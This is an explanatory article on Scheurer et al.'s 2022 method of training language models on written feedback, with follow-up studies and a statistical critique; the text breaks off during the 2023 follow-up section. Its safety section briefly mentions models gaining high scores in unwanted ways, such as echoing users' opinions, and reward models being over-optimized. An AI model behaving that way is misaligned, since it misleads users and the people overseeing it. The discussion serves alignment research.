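# "Training Language Models with Language Feedback" (Scheurer et al., 2022)

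## Why train a language model on written comments instead of comparisons?

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* is a short machine-learning paper by Jérémy Scheurer, Jon Ander Campos, Ethan Perez and three colleagues, based mainly at New York University. They first posted it in April 2022 and took it to a workshop of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) the next month. The workshop, *The First Workshop on Learning with Natural Language Supervision* (2022), limited submissions to four pages plus appendices and had both an archival and a non-archival track. *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer et al., 2024), the journal article that grew out of the project, calls the 2022 paper "non-archival", so the earlier paper is best read as a first report.

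The usual way to train a language model on human judgements was to show people two outputs and ask which was better. Scheurer et al. thought that the answer leaves out most of what a careful reader has noticed. They proposed that people instead write comments on a model's outputs. A model then produces several rewrites of each output that follow its comment, and the best one becomes an example for training the original model further.

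### How comparisons train a model

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, having learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A developer who wants a summarizer can fine-tune a model on articles paired with human-written summaries. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) gives two reasons why this kind of imitation falls short. It does not distinguish an invented fact from a slightly odd synonym, and it teaches the model to copy bad examples along with good ones.

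A team at OpenAI developed an alternative that is a standard example of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They took posts from Reddit, where users often add a short summary of their post labeled "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). Hired labelers read a post and two summaries of it and picked the better one. This kind of judgement is called comparison feedback, and the team released 64,832 of them.

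The comparisons then served to train a reward model, a model that predicts how highly people would rate an output. It takes in a post and a summary and returns a single number, r. For each comparison, training tries to make the following loss small:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen summary) − r(rejected summary))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the reward model scores summary A two points above summary B, it predicts that people will prefer A about 88% of the time. The loss is 0.13 if the labeler picked A and 2.13 if the labeler picked B, and training adjusts the scores to reduce the loss.

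In the last stage, the summarizing model writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, adjusts the summarizing model towards higher scores. A penalty limits how far it drifts from the fine-tuned model it started as. The reward model scores each summary as a whole, not word by word.

Labelers preferred summaries from a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large, fine-tuned only on human summaries, the figure was 43%. But the labels took thousands of hours of paid work, and the reinforcement learning for a larger model, with 6.7 billion parameters, took about 320 GPU-days. Stiennon and colleagues suggested trying richer kinds of feedback, such as having labelers edit outputs or explain their preferences.

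### The information argument

A comparison records which summary a labeler preferred, but not why. In one Reddit post from the 2022 paper, a woman suspects that her boyfriend lied to her about visiting an old flame. The model's first summary asked whether she should raise this with her "committed boyfriend". If a labeler preferred another summary, the reason could be the word "committed", a missing detail, the length, or the tone, but the label would be the same. A model needs many such labels to learn which features mattered.

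Scheurer et al. instead used language feedback, a free-form written comment on what is wrong with an output or how to improve it. The comment on this summary was a request to remove "committed", because the post does not stress it, and to add that the suspected visit came about four months into the relationship, that the boyfriend had already denied it when both of them were drunk, and that he had lied before. Because the comment describes the faults directly, they don't have to be inferred from other examples.

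In a 2022 interview on the podcast The Inside View, in the episode *Ethan Perez*, Perez said that a comparison gives the model "one bit of information or even less than one bit" about how to improve, and that it is hard to tell which of a hundred words deserve the credit or the blame.

The figure follows from the standard definition of information. If the probability that the labeler picks summary A is p, then the answer carries on average

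H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

This average is highest, at 1 bit, when p = 0.5 and both answers are equally likely. If one answer has a 90% chance, the average falls to about 0.47 bits, because the likely answer carries only 0.15 bits and the unlikely one, which carries 3.3 bits, comes up only 10% of the time. The 64,832 comparisons therefore hold at most 64,832 bits in total, or about eight kilobytes.

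Disagreement between annotators further reduces the useful information in a comparison. In the authors' larger 2023 follow-up study, any two annotators agreed on about 70% of comparisons in a sample of only ten posts. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, one annotator's choice provides only about 0.12 bits of information about another's.

A comment has no such limit. A comment that only identifies one of sixteen equally likely faults carries 4 bits, and a comment can also describe how to fix the fault. But some of the information in the text is not about what people want. Two people can describe the same fault in different words, and the difference in wording still counts as information in the technical sense. People also disagree in their comments, as they do in comparisons, but disagreement between comments is harder to count. The arithmetic therefore gives a firm upper limit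 for comparisons but only a plausible guess for comments.

The OpenAI work offers some evidence that the ambiguity does harm. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers make small edits that improved a summary, then checked whether the reward model scored the edited version higher. When the edit made the summary shorter, human evaluators preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. Longer summaries are often better because they cover more of the post, and the reward model had apparently learned to treat length as a partial proxy for quality. A comment such as "mention the earlier denial" would have been harder to misread as a preference for length.

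On the other hand, the same reward model scored the original above a version with the participants' roles swapped 97.2% of the time, although no one had labelled wrong roles as a fault in its training data. Many comparisons together can convey a fairly detailed picture of what people want, even though each conveys little. However, improvement is slow, as doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1%.

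### What a comment costs

Information per judgement is not the same as information per minute, and a person who writes a comment works for longer than one who clicks on the better of two summaries. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, the follow-up mentioned above, timed their hired annotators at all the tasks involved. Leaving out times under 20 seconds or over seven minutes, they found these averages:

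| Task | Average time |
|---|---|
| Choosing the better of two summaries | 61.5 seconds |
| Writing a comment on one summary | 182.5 seconds |
| Writing an ideal summary | 195.5 seconds |

A comment therefore has to be worth about three comparisons to justify the time it takes. In terms of information, this is easy to achieve, since three comparisons carry at most 3 bits, and a comment that identifies one of eight equally likely faults carries as much. At these speeds, roughly 21,800 comments could be written in the time needed for 64,832 comparisons. Accounting for time thus cuts the information advantage of comments to a third but doesn't eliminate it.

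The case for comments is weaker when they are compared with ideal summaries. Writing a good summary takes an annotator only about 13 seconds (7%) longer than writing a comment, and a developer can fine-tune on the summary directly. This comparison is a little rough because the same person did all three tasks for a given post, and had already read and criticized other attempts before writing a summary. Comments should save more labor where finding a fault is much easier than fixing it, and a summary of at most 48 tokens is close to the worst case for that argument. Chen and colleagues make the argument for code, where a person may see at a high level what is wrong with a program, but repairing it can mean restructuring the code, reading documentation and running tests.

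Written comments also help only if the model can act on them. Scheurer et al. found that only the largest GPT-3 models they tried, with 175 billion parameters, could follow written corrections with any regularity. Comparisons don't require this ability, because the reward model only needs to learn a score.

Comparisons have another advantage, which the authors acknowledged in a 2023 LessWrong post, *Imitation Learning from Language Feedback* (ILF, their name for the generalized method). Developers can use comparisons to train a reward model, which can then score any number of new outputs, whereas a written comment applies to only one output. The authors hoped that models would eventually write the comments themselves, which would remove this difference, but they left open whether those comments would be good enough. They also granted that their papers had not demonstrated higher sample efficiency,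 meaning better results from the same number of human judgements.

*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024), by another group, describes a method called ALT. It matched PPO on summarization with only 20% of the samples and beat it at reducing toxic output, which is what one would expect if text carries more information per sample. But a sample with a comment can take longer to produce, so using fewer samples may not reduce the total work.

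### The safety case

The 2022 paper presents comments mainly as a more informative signal than comparisons. In the 2023 post, the authors also argued that training on comments might be safer than RLHF.

Scheurer et al. first argue that approval alone can be ambiguous. For example, a model controlling a game character might get approval for a run in which the character went right and reached the goal. The approval fits both "reach the goal" and "go right", and the model may learn the wrong rule. If it learns "go right", it will behave well until the goal is on the left. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. It differs from goal misspecification, where the training signal itself rewards the wrong thing. Scheurer et al. at first conflated the two in their post, then corrected it after a reader objected. The distinction helps their argument because a written comment such as "you should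 have run to the goal" rules out "go right".

"Training Language Models with Language Feedback" also argued that people can comment on how a model works as well as on what it finally produces. A person can criticize one step in a chain of reasoning, or one draft of a program, before the model goes on. When training rewards only the result, the model may earn a high score in a way nobody wanted, for instance by repeating a user's own opinions back to them. The paper called its method process-based in a further sense, because the rewritten outputs guide what the model learns at each training step. That seems a stretch for the summarization experiments, which used comments on finished summaries and did not test feedback on the process.

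The authors also pointed out that their method trains a model to imitate selected texts, without using reinforcement learning to maximize a score. When Stiennon and colleagues optimized hard against an early reward model, its scores became negatively correlated with people's actual preferences. The post acknowledges that alignment researchers disagreed about whether imitation is safer overall. Imitation can also be dangerous if a model comes to predict what a badly behaved AI would write.

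Training on written comments still requires people who can judge the model's output. Scheurer et al. acknowledged that their method shares RLHF's problem of scalable oversight, which is how to supervise AI systems on work that people cannot easily check. Someone who does not notice that a piece of medical advice is wrong will write a useless comment on it, just as they would pick the wrong answer in a comparison. Scheurer et al. wrote that without a solution, the method may not reliably make models safe, and suggested that AI assistants could help people write comments. Perez offered another partial solution in the interview. If comments cut the number of labels a hundredfold, which he thought possible, developers could afford to pay doctors or lawyers instead of crowd workers.

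Chen and colleagues nevertheless call the approach a weak version of scalable oversight, because people can improve a model by evaluating its outputs without producing better ones. That description is fair for tasks where judging an output is easier than producing one, but the approach offers little for tasks where people can do neither.

### Feedback is not explanation

Researchers had trained models on written explanations before 2022, but most of that work dealt with classification, where a model chooses from a fixed set of labels. For example, a person might label a product review as negative and add that the writer asks for a refund. The explanation gives the reason for a label that is already correct. Scheurer and colleagues describe the results of training classifiers this way as mixed.

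Language feedback describes how to improve a flawed output. This suits open-ended tasks like summarization, which have no fixed list of answers or single correct one. Some earlier researchers also collected such comments, but used them to train models to rank candidate answers. "Training Language Models with Language Feedback" instead aims to make the model write better text. A comment alone is not enough for this because, unlike an explanation that accompanies a correct answer, a comment on a bad summary does not supply a good one.

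## How does the method turn a comment into training data?

In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) produced the good summary by having the language model that wrote the first summary rewrite it based on the comment.

### The three steps

Let x be the input (a Reddit post and its title), y the initial summary and f the comment. The authors took 100 posts and had InstructGPT (FeedME), the instruction-following version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, write y for each one. They wrote the comments themselves. The algorithm then runs as follows:

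1. **Refine.** InstructGPT receives x, y and f, with an instruction to write a better summary that incorporates the feedback. It produces 20 refinements, y′₁ to y′₂₀, which differ because the model picks each token partly at random.
2. **Select.** A scoring function S rates how well each refinement follows the comment, and the authors keep the one with the highest score.
3. **Fine-tune.** The authors train GPT-3 to produce the chosen refinement when it receives x alone.

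The scoring function relies on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and the model that produces it has learned to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. If E(f) and E(y′) are the embeddings of the comment and a refinement, the score is their cosine similarity:

S(y′) = E(f) · E(y′) / (|E(f)| |E(y′)|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists. The bottom is the product of the lists' lengths when each list is pictured as an arrow in space. The score is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96.

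Scheurer et al. scored each refined summary by its similarity to the comment on the original summary, because comments often describe what the ideal text would look like. For example, a request to mention an earlier lie has a lot in common with a summary that mentions it. This works less well for deletions, since a request to remove a word contains that word, and the score could favor a refinement that keeps it. The authors replaced this scoring rule in 2023, after it failed on comments from hired annotators.

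Fine-tuning minimizes −log π(y′ | x), where π(y′ | x) is the probability that GPT-3 assigns to the chosen refinement given the post. This is the same loss a developer would use to train on human-written summaries. It would have made sense to fine-tune InstructGPT, which wrote the initial summaries, but OpenAI's API (the online service through which Scheurer et al. used both models) did not yet allow it. GPT-3 therefore learned from another model's writing, and part of what it learned may have been to write like InstructGPT. To check for this, Scheurer et al. also fine-tuned a copy of GPT-3 on the initial summaries.

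People comment only during training, and the trained model needs only a post. Other researchers had used written feedback to correct a model's mistakes as they came up, for example in code generation, which required someone to supply feedback every time.

### One comment, point by point

The post about the boyfriend and the old flame shows what survives these steps. The selected refinement dealt with the comment's five points like this:

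| Point in the comment | Chosen refinement |
|---|---|
| Remove "committed" | Removed |
| The suspected visit came early, about four months into the relationship | Says "early on in their relationship" but leaves out the four months |
| He denied it when both of them were drunk | Says he denied it "when asked drunk", so it is unclear who was drunk |
| He has lied before | Included |
| She wonders whether to raise it again, as it would bring her peace but she has already asked once | Says she is considering asking because it bothers her, and only implies that she has asked before |

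The improved summary reflected most of the comment but lost some of its detail. The comment made the difference in this case, because when InstructGPT was asked to improve the same summary without one, it kept "committed" and added only that the author was torn about what to do.

Refinements didn't always include what the comment asked for. In another of the paper's examples, a 19-year-old woman is unhappy with a man who doesn't want anything serious. The comment asked the summary to say that they had been together for seven months, that he didn't want sex and that she thought she was in love. The chosen refinement conveyed her frustration but left out all three facts. The 48-token limit on summaries may be part of the reason, since some comments were longer than that.

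### Can a model follow a comment at all?

The method depends on the refinement step, so Scheurer and colleagues first tested that step on an artificial task where they could check the answers automatically. They generated sentences containing "nice person" and one to ten offensive words from a list of 25, then told a model to remove one, two or three of the offensive words and leave the rest unchanged. In their example, the model has to remove "jerk" from "You are such a jerk, and a nice person, and an idiot". An answer counted as correct only if it matched the target sentence exactly.

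| Estimated parameters | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 1.3 billion | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| 6.7 billion | 8.7% | 5.4% |
| 175 billion | 38.5% | 35.6% |

Scheurer et al. therefore ran the summarization experiment with only the largest models. A rerun for the 2023 follow-up gave nearly the same figures. But even the largest models failed more than 60% of the time on an easy task, so the 2022 abstract's claim that they "accurately incorporate feedback" is generous.

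However, exact matching is a harsh standard. In the printed example, the target sentence also drops a comma, a change the instruction didn't include, so a model could fail by following the instruction exactly. Each model also got only one attempt per sentence. In the summarization experiment, the model got 20 attempts, which helps if some are good and the scoring function can find them.

The size threshold applied to the models of 2022. By 2026, researchers had successfully trained a model with 8 billion parameters on its own feedback-guided revisions, in work described below. The difficulty of following feedback on hard problems lasted longer. In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 and the Gemini 2.5 models, all from 2025, on difficult mathematics, programming and puzzles. A teacher model with access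 to the solution or to test results gave hints after each wrong answer. All the models still left many problems unsolved after several rounds, and in one case Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same wrong answer three times in a row. Reinforcement learning on such dialogues brought Flash nearly up to the level of the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on a hard mathematics test, so the ability to use feedback depends partly on training.

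### A mathematical justification

The 2022 paper presents the algorithm as a practical recipe. In 2023, Scheurer and colleagues derived a generalized version, ILF, from a broader goal. Suppose that R(y′) measures how good y′ is as a summary of post x. The ideal model would produce summaries according to a target distribution p* in which better ones are more likely:

p*(y′ | x) ∝ exp(βR(y′))

β controls how strongly the target favors better summaries. If two summaries have R values of 1 and 0.5, the better one is 2.7 times as likely as the other when β = 2, and about 22,000 times as likely when β = 20.

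To bring the model close to this target, training should minimize −Σ p*(y′ | x) log π(y′ | x), summed over every possible summary y′. There are too many summaries to add up, and no one can sample from p* directly, so the method uses importance sampling. It draws samples from an easier distribution q and weights each one by p*/q to correct for the difference. Here q is the distribution of summaries produced when a model writes a draft, a person comments on it and a model refines it. The correction works best when q is close to p*, and the comments are meant to bring it closer.

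The weights require q(y′), the probability that this process would produce a particular refinement. Calculating it would mean adding up over every possible draft and comment. The authors instead assume that q is the same for all the sampled refinements. After rescaling so that they sum to 1, the weights become

wᵢ = exp(βRᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βRⱼ)

Finally, Scheurer et al. let β go to infinity, which gives the best refinement a weight of 1 and the others 0. The loss is then −log π(y′ | x) for the best refinement, and minimizing it is ordinary supervised learning.

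The least believable assumption is that q is constant, because language models assign very different probabilities to different texts. If each of 40 tokens is 10% more likely in one refinement than in another, the whole text is about 45 times as likely. This error does little harm, because as β grows, any difference in R eventually outweighs a fixed difference in q. It still matters which refinements the process produces, since the method can only choose among those.

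In practice, more depends on R. Quality can't be measured directly, so Scheurer et al. instead score how well each refinement follows the comment. With β at infinity, the method selects the refinement with the highest score, however small the margin, so a poor scoring function can put full weight on a mediocre summary. Letting β go to infinity also fits badly with their claim that the method, unlike reinforcement learning, aims at a diverse set of good outputs, because in the limit the target contains only the best output, or several if they tie.

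### Having models write the comments

If a model wrote the comments, people would no longer have to comment on every new output. Two groups had published work on model-written critiques by the end of 2022.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned models on human-written critiques of summaries, mainly to help human reviewers. Reviewers shown eight model-written critiques found about 50% more flaws than those working alone. When someone had deliberately written a misleading summary, assisted reviewers caught the intended flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% without help. But people still found human critiques substantially more helpful than the model's.

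Saunders and colleagues also had models refine their own summaries. Large models improved theirs, while small ones barely did, which agrees with the word-removal test. It was less clear that the critiques caused the improvement. Refining with a critique beat refining without one only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it rated most helpful. Writing several refinements without any critique and keeping the best may have worked even better.

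Anthropic went further and trained a model on the results. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) gave a helpful model prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The model criticized each answer according to one of 16 written principles, such as avoiding illegal or toxic content, and then revised it. It did this four times for each of 182,831 prompts, producing 731,324 critiques. At the average speed of the annotators timed in 2023, people would have needed about 37,000 hours to write them. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.

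Scheurer and colleagues later described Bai and colleagues' method as a version of their own in which a model writes the feedback. This is broadly accurate, but Bai and colleagues trained on the revisions from all four rounds instead of selecting the best.

The critiques mattered little for large models. When the researchers skipped them and asked directly for a revision, the results were about equally harmless. Many of the critiques were also inaccurate or overstated. They probably added little because the request for a revision already specified what kind of content to remove. In the Reddit example, by contrast, the comment pointed to specific facts that a general instruction would not have identified.

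Fine-tuning on revisions was not enough by itself either. The resulting model was less harmful than one trained with RLHF only to be helpful, but more harmful than one trained with RLHF to be both helpful and harmless. To do better than both, Bai and colleagues added a stage of reinforcement learning, which again relied on comparisons between answers. For the comparisons about harm, a model judged which of two answers was less harmful.

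### Training on more of the comment

The 2022 method finetunes GPT-3 on the post and the improved summary, without the comment. This training data doesn't indicate that "committed" was a mistake, so the model can learn from the comment only what the improved summary expresses.

The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma et al., 2026) contrasts this with later methods, such as ALT, that keep the feedback in the model's input during training. Those methods preserve more information, but the survey warns that a model may learn to follow comments even when they are wrong.

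Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, also wanted a model that would do well without feedback at test time. In their setup, a model answers a question, receives a critique and tries again. They found that ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts mostly improved the second, so they proposed two ways to carry the benefit over to the first.

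One method, Self Distillation, trains the model to produce its second answer from the question alone. Each second answer is weighted by its reward minus the average reward of the first attempts. If a quarter of the first attempts were right, a correct second answer gets a weight of 0.75 and an incorrect one gets −0.25, so training makes correct answers more likely and incorrect ones less likely. Imitating only the correct second answers, which Song and colleagues treat as the counterpart of ILF, worked less well in their tests because it ignores the failures. They also tried using importance weights to correct for the difference between the two attempts, but this made training unstable. Leaving out the importance weights worked better, which gives some practical support for the shortcut in the 2023 derivation.

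The other method, Feedback Modeling, trains the model to predict the text of the critique from the question and its own answer, alongside the usual reinforcement learning. The trained model can also criticize its own answers at test time, though the gains level off after a few rounds.

The learner was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 8 billion parameters, and the critiques came from a Qwen3 model with 235 billion. The baseline was GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares the rewards of several answers to the same question. These are some of the results for first answers, without feedback:

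| Task | Before training | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts | Self Distillation | Feedback Modeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix (puzzles) | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| LitBench (stories, scored 1–10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

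The gains were very large on Knights and Knaves but only a few points on MATH500. To check whether the content of the critiques mattered, Song and colleagues replaced them with a sentence indicating only whether the answer was correct. Self Distillation then did worse, which is consistent with the information argument. But a much larger model wrote the critiques, so some of the improvement may come from its greater knowledge. The experiment also did not include comments written by people.

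Other researchers have used feedback to correct individual tokens. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) has the model reconsider its original answer after receiving feedback. Tokens that become less likely after the feedback are probably where the model went wrong, and training lowers their probability. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, found that this kind of training works best with a critique that goes through the model's reasoning step by step. Training with these critiques beat GRPO by 16.11 percentage points and self-distillation with a reference solution by 5.27.

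Like the 2022 method, these methods still depend on how well the model can interpret feedback. Li, Nijkamp and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* that learning stalls if this ability stays fixed while the rest of the model improves. Their method therefore alternates between training the model to interpret feedback and training it to answer without feedback.

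## What did the 2022 summarization experiment show?

Scheurer et al. tested the method on posts from a Reddit dataset OpenAI had used to study comparison feedback. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on the refinements for 100 posts, then had it summarize 100 new ones. The abstract describes the result as "roughly human-level summarization ability", but most of the improvement came from imitating InstructGPT and did not depend on the comments.

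### Who wrote and who judged

The researchers limited summaries to 48 tokens and cut any unfinished sentence from the end. They trained GPT-3 on the 100 training examples four times over. To choose the training settings, they repeatedly trained on four fifths of the examples and checked the result on the remaining fifth, without using the test posts.

People judged the summaries because automatic scores work badly for this task. ROUGE, a common one, measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE matched their labelers' judgments about 57% of the time on summaries from models fine-tuned on human examples, and no more often than chance on summaries from their RLHF models.

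All the people involved in the 2022 experiment were authors of the paper:

| Task | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Writing comments on the initial summaries | Two authors |
| Ranking the refinements by quality | Two other authors |
| Checking whether refinements followed the comments | One author |
| Judging the final models | One author |

The authors don't state whether the person who judged the final models had also written comments.

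To compare the refinements, the judges ranked five summaries of each post. They could declare ties because InstructGPT often returned an exact copy when asked to improve a summary without being given a comment. Two summaries tied for second place each received a rank of 2.5, and a tie counted as half a win.

### Where the gain came from

The main test measured how often the judge preferred each model's summary to the reference summary, which was the one the Reddit user had written:

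| Model | Win rate against reference summaries |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 without fine-tuning | 19.0% |
| InstructGPT | 35.0% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on initial summaries | 44.0% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on chosen refinements (the method) | 51.0 ± 5.0% |

The method raised GPT-3's win rate by 32 percentage points. Fine-tuning on InstructGPT's initial summaries, without any comments, raised it by 25 points. The comments, and the rewriting and selection based on them, added the other seven.

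The large first improvement is not very surprising, because GPT-3 had learned to continue text, not to follow instructions, and 100 examples can show it what kind of continuation to write. More surprisingly, the copy trained on InstructGPT's summaries scored nine points higher than InstructGPT itself, though that gap is small enough to be chance.

The authors also compared the two fine-tuned models directly. The judge preferred the one trained on refinements 57.0 ± 5.0% of the time. The figure after the ± sign is the standard error, which indicates how much the result would typically vary with a different sample of test posts. For a win rate p measured on n posts, ignoring ties, it is

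SE = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.57 × 0.43 / 100) ≈ 0.05.

The win rate is seven points, or 1.4 standard errors, above an even split. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 47% to 67%, which includes a tie. If the two models were equally good, the one trained on refinements would still win at least 57 of 100 comparisons about one time in ten.

This method can produce intervals that are too narrow when a test is small. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports that, in simulations with 100 test items, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The method fails most obviously near 0% and 100%, however, and the choice of method makes little difference here. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives the paper recommends, runs from 47% to 66%.

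The test was too small to detect an effect of this size reliably. If the true win rate were 57%, an 80% chance of a statistically significant result would have required about 400 test posts. The standard error reflects only the choice of test posts, but the result could also have changed with another training run, a different set of 100 comments or another judge.

### Did the comments improve the summaries?

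There is stronger evidence for the comments one step earlier, in the refinements themselves. The two authors who had not written comments ranked the initial summary of each post against three kinds of refinement and the Reddit user's own summary. Scheurer and colleagues listed the exact figures in their 2023 follow-up:

| Summary | Win rate over the initial summary |
|---|---|
| Refinement with comment, best of 20 | 67.0 ± 3.1% |
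| Refinement with comment, no selection | 60.5 ± 3.0% |
| Refinement without comment | 50.3 ± 2.6% |
| Reddit user's own summary | 60.8 ± 3.4% |

On average, InstructGPT improved summaries only when it also received a comment. The comment raised the win rate by about ten percentage points, and choosing the refinement most similar to the comment raised it by another six or seven. The total gain over refining without a comment is about four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be chance. The gain from the selection step alone is less certain, at about 1.5 standard errors.

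One of the paper's examples shows all three kinds of refinement. In the original post, a woman writes that she feels uneasy about her boyfriend's invitation to spend Mother's Day with his parents. The comment was that the summary should mention that the relationship was new, that the couple hadn't discussed a future together, and that she couldn't be with her own mother that day. Without the comment, InstructGPT added only a capital letter and a comma to the summary. With the comment but no selection, it left out her mother and added advice that she should go. The selected refinement mentioned both her mother and the undiscussed future, but dropped her question about whether this was too soon, which was the reason for the post.

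One author also checked whether the refinements used the comments. Refinements incorporated at least one point from the comment 72% of the time, compared with 15% for refinements produced without the comment. This is good evidence that InstructGPT was responding to the comments, although the standard is lenient, since a refinement could ignore four of the five points about the boyfriend and the old flame and still pass.

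Length may explain part of the judges' preference. People often comment that facts are missing, and adding those facts makes a summary longer. In the old-flame example, the initial summary has 15 words, the Reddit user's has 23 and the chosen refinement has 40. Stiennon and colleagues found that length accounted for about a third of the gap between their 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model and the equivalent model trained only on human summaries. They estimated this with a statistical model that predicted labelers' choices from each summary's source and the ratio of the lengths. The 2022 win rates are not adjusted for length. If the judges were rewarding extra detail of any kind, a plain instruction to include more of it might have achieved some of the same gain.

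So the improvement was clearer in the training examples than in the model trained on them. Some loss is to be expected, because GPT-3 had to learn what good summaries have in common from 100 refinements alone. A comment that adds a fact about one couple to a summary helps with other posts only if the model learns to include that kind of fact.

### Do comments help most on bad summaries?

The authors also grouped the results by where the initial summary had come in the ranking of five. They then calculated how often refinements beat it:

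| Place of the initial summary | Refinement with comment | Refinement without comment |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 7.8 ± 4.0% | 31.25 ± 5.8% |
| Fourth | 83.0 ± 3.9% | 49.0 ± 5.4% |

Scheurer et al. concluded that comments help more on bad summaries, which leave more room for improvement. This is plausible, but the ranking itself produces much of the pattern. Ties aside, a summary ranked fourth of five has by definition lost to three of the other four, so those four beat it 75% of the time on average, however they were produced. For a summary ranked second, the average is 25%.

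Against summaries ranked fourth, refinements with comments won 83% of the time, which is about what this arithmetic requires. Refinements without comments won only 49% of the time, so the other three kinds of summary had to average about 84% to bring the overall average to 75%. Ties change these numbers somewhat, but a high win rate against summaries already known to have ranked badly is weak evidence that comments are especially useful in these cases.

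For second-place summaries, refinements with comments did much worse than refinements without them. A refinement without a comment often leaves the summary unchanged and results in a tie, while a refinement with a comment changes a summary that may already be good. The method picked the refinement most similar to the comment, with no option to keep the initial summary, so some of the 100 training examples were probably worse than the summaries they replaced.

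A better test would have one group of judges score the initial summaries without seeing the refinements, and another group compare each initial summary with its refinement. An initial summary's score would then not depend on how well its refinements turned out.

### What "human-level" meant

The claim of roughly human-level ability is based on the 51.0% win rate against human summaries, which were the line or two that Reddit users added to their own posts. For the post about the old flame, the user's summary begins "Asked my bf once if he went to go meet a girl". It leaves out the boyfriend's earlier lies and that the suspected visit came early in the relationship.

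OpenAI had filtered the collection for quality, partly by keeping only user summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. Even so, Stiennon and colleagues' labelers gave the top score for overall quality to just 23% of the users' summaries, compared with 45% of those from the 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model. For the 2023 study, Scheurer and colleagues paid annotators to write good summaries, and judges preferred these to the Reddit users' summaries about 72% of the time.

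Models had already passed this standard in 2020, when judges preferred the summaries of OpenAI's 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to Reddit users' summaries 61% of the time. That model was less than a hundredth of the size of GPT-3. Judges still preferred the larger RLHF model's summaries about 65% of the time after the adjustment for length. These percentages are not directly comparable with the 2022 result because the two studies used different judges. The 2022 result is notable mainly for how little feedback it took, since OpenAI had collected about 650 times as many human judgments. It is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of 41% to 61% around 51.0%.

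### What the experiment left out

The paper's main argument was that a comment teaches a model more than a comparison does, but its experiment did not include a model trained on comparisons of the same posts. Such a test would have taken little extra work. At the speeds annotators reached in 2023, writing 100 comments takes about five hours, enough time for roughly 300 comparisons. Without that test, the experiment cannot show whether those five hours would have been better spent on comments or comparisons.

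"Training Language Models with Language Feedback" also has no comparison with GPT-3 fine-tuned on the Reddit users' own summaries of the 100 training posts. The dataset already included those summaries, so the comparison would have shown whether commenting on a model's summaries was worth the extra effort.

Independent judges would have made the results more convincing. One author's preferences decided the final result of the 2022 experiment, and choosing between summaries is partly a matter of taste. OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another on only about 73% of a set of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Using the majority vote of three labelers instead of one label raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Random errors by a single judge tend to pull win rates towards 50%, which could have hidden a real advantage for the method. But colleagues on a small project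 may share ideas about what makes a good summary, so a model trained on the team's comments could do better with a judge from the team than with an outsider.

The experiment covered only one task on a narrow range of subjects. About two thirds of the posts in OpenAI's filtered collection concern relationships, where a missing detail about who did what is easy to notice and describe in a sentence. Chen and colleagues later applied the approach to other tasks, including writing code.

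## Did the findings hold up with more data and independent judges?

"Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale" (Scheurer et al., 2023) repeated the summarization experiment with fifty times as many comments, and with other people hired to write the comments and judge the results. The advantage originally found with 100 comments disappeared. With 5,000 comments, the method slightly outperformed ordinary fine-tuning, but a simpler method using comparisons between summaries did better.

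### A larger experiment

Scheurer and colleagues used 5,000 Reddit posts for training and 698 for testing. They selected 31 annotators through the data-labeling company Surge AI and spent about $40,000 collecting the data and judging the results.

InstructGPT wrote three summaries of each training post. An annotator picked the better of two, commented on the third and then wrote an ideal summary. This gave the authors comparisons, comments and human-written summaries for the same posts, so they could run the tests missing from the 2022 paper.

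The comments also changed. Under the 2022 instructions, annotators described how to improve the summary. Under the new ones, they described only its most important shortcoming, in any form they liked, and their comments averaged 20 tokens. Of these comments, 77% were about missing information and 16% about factual errors.

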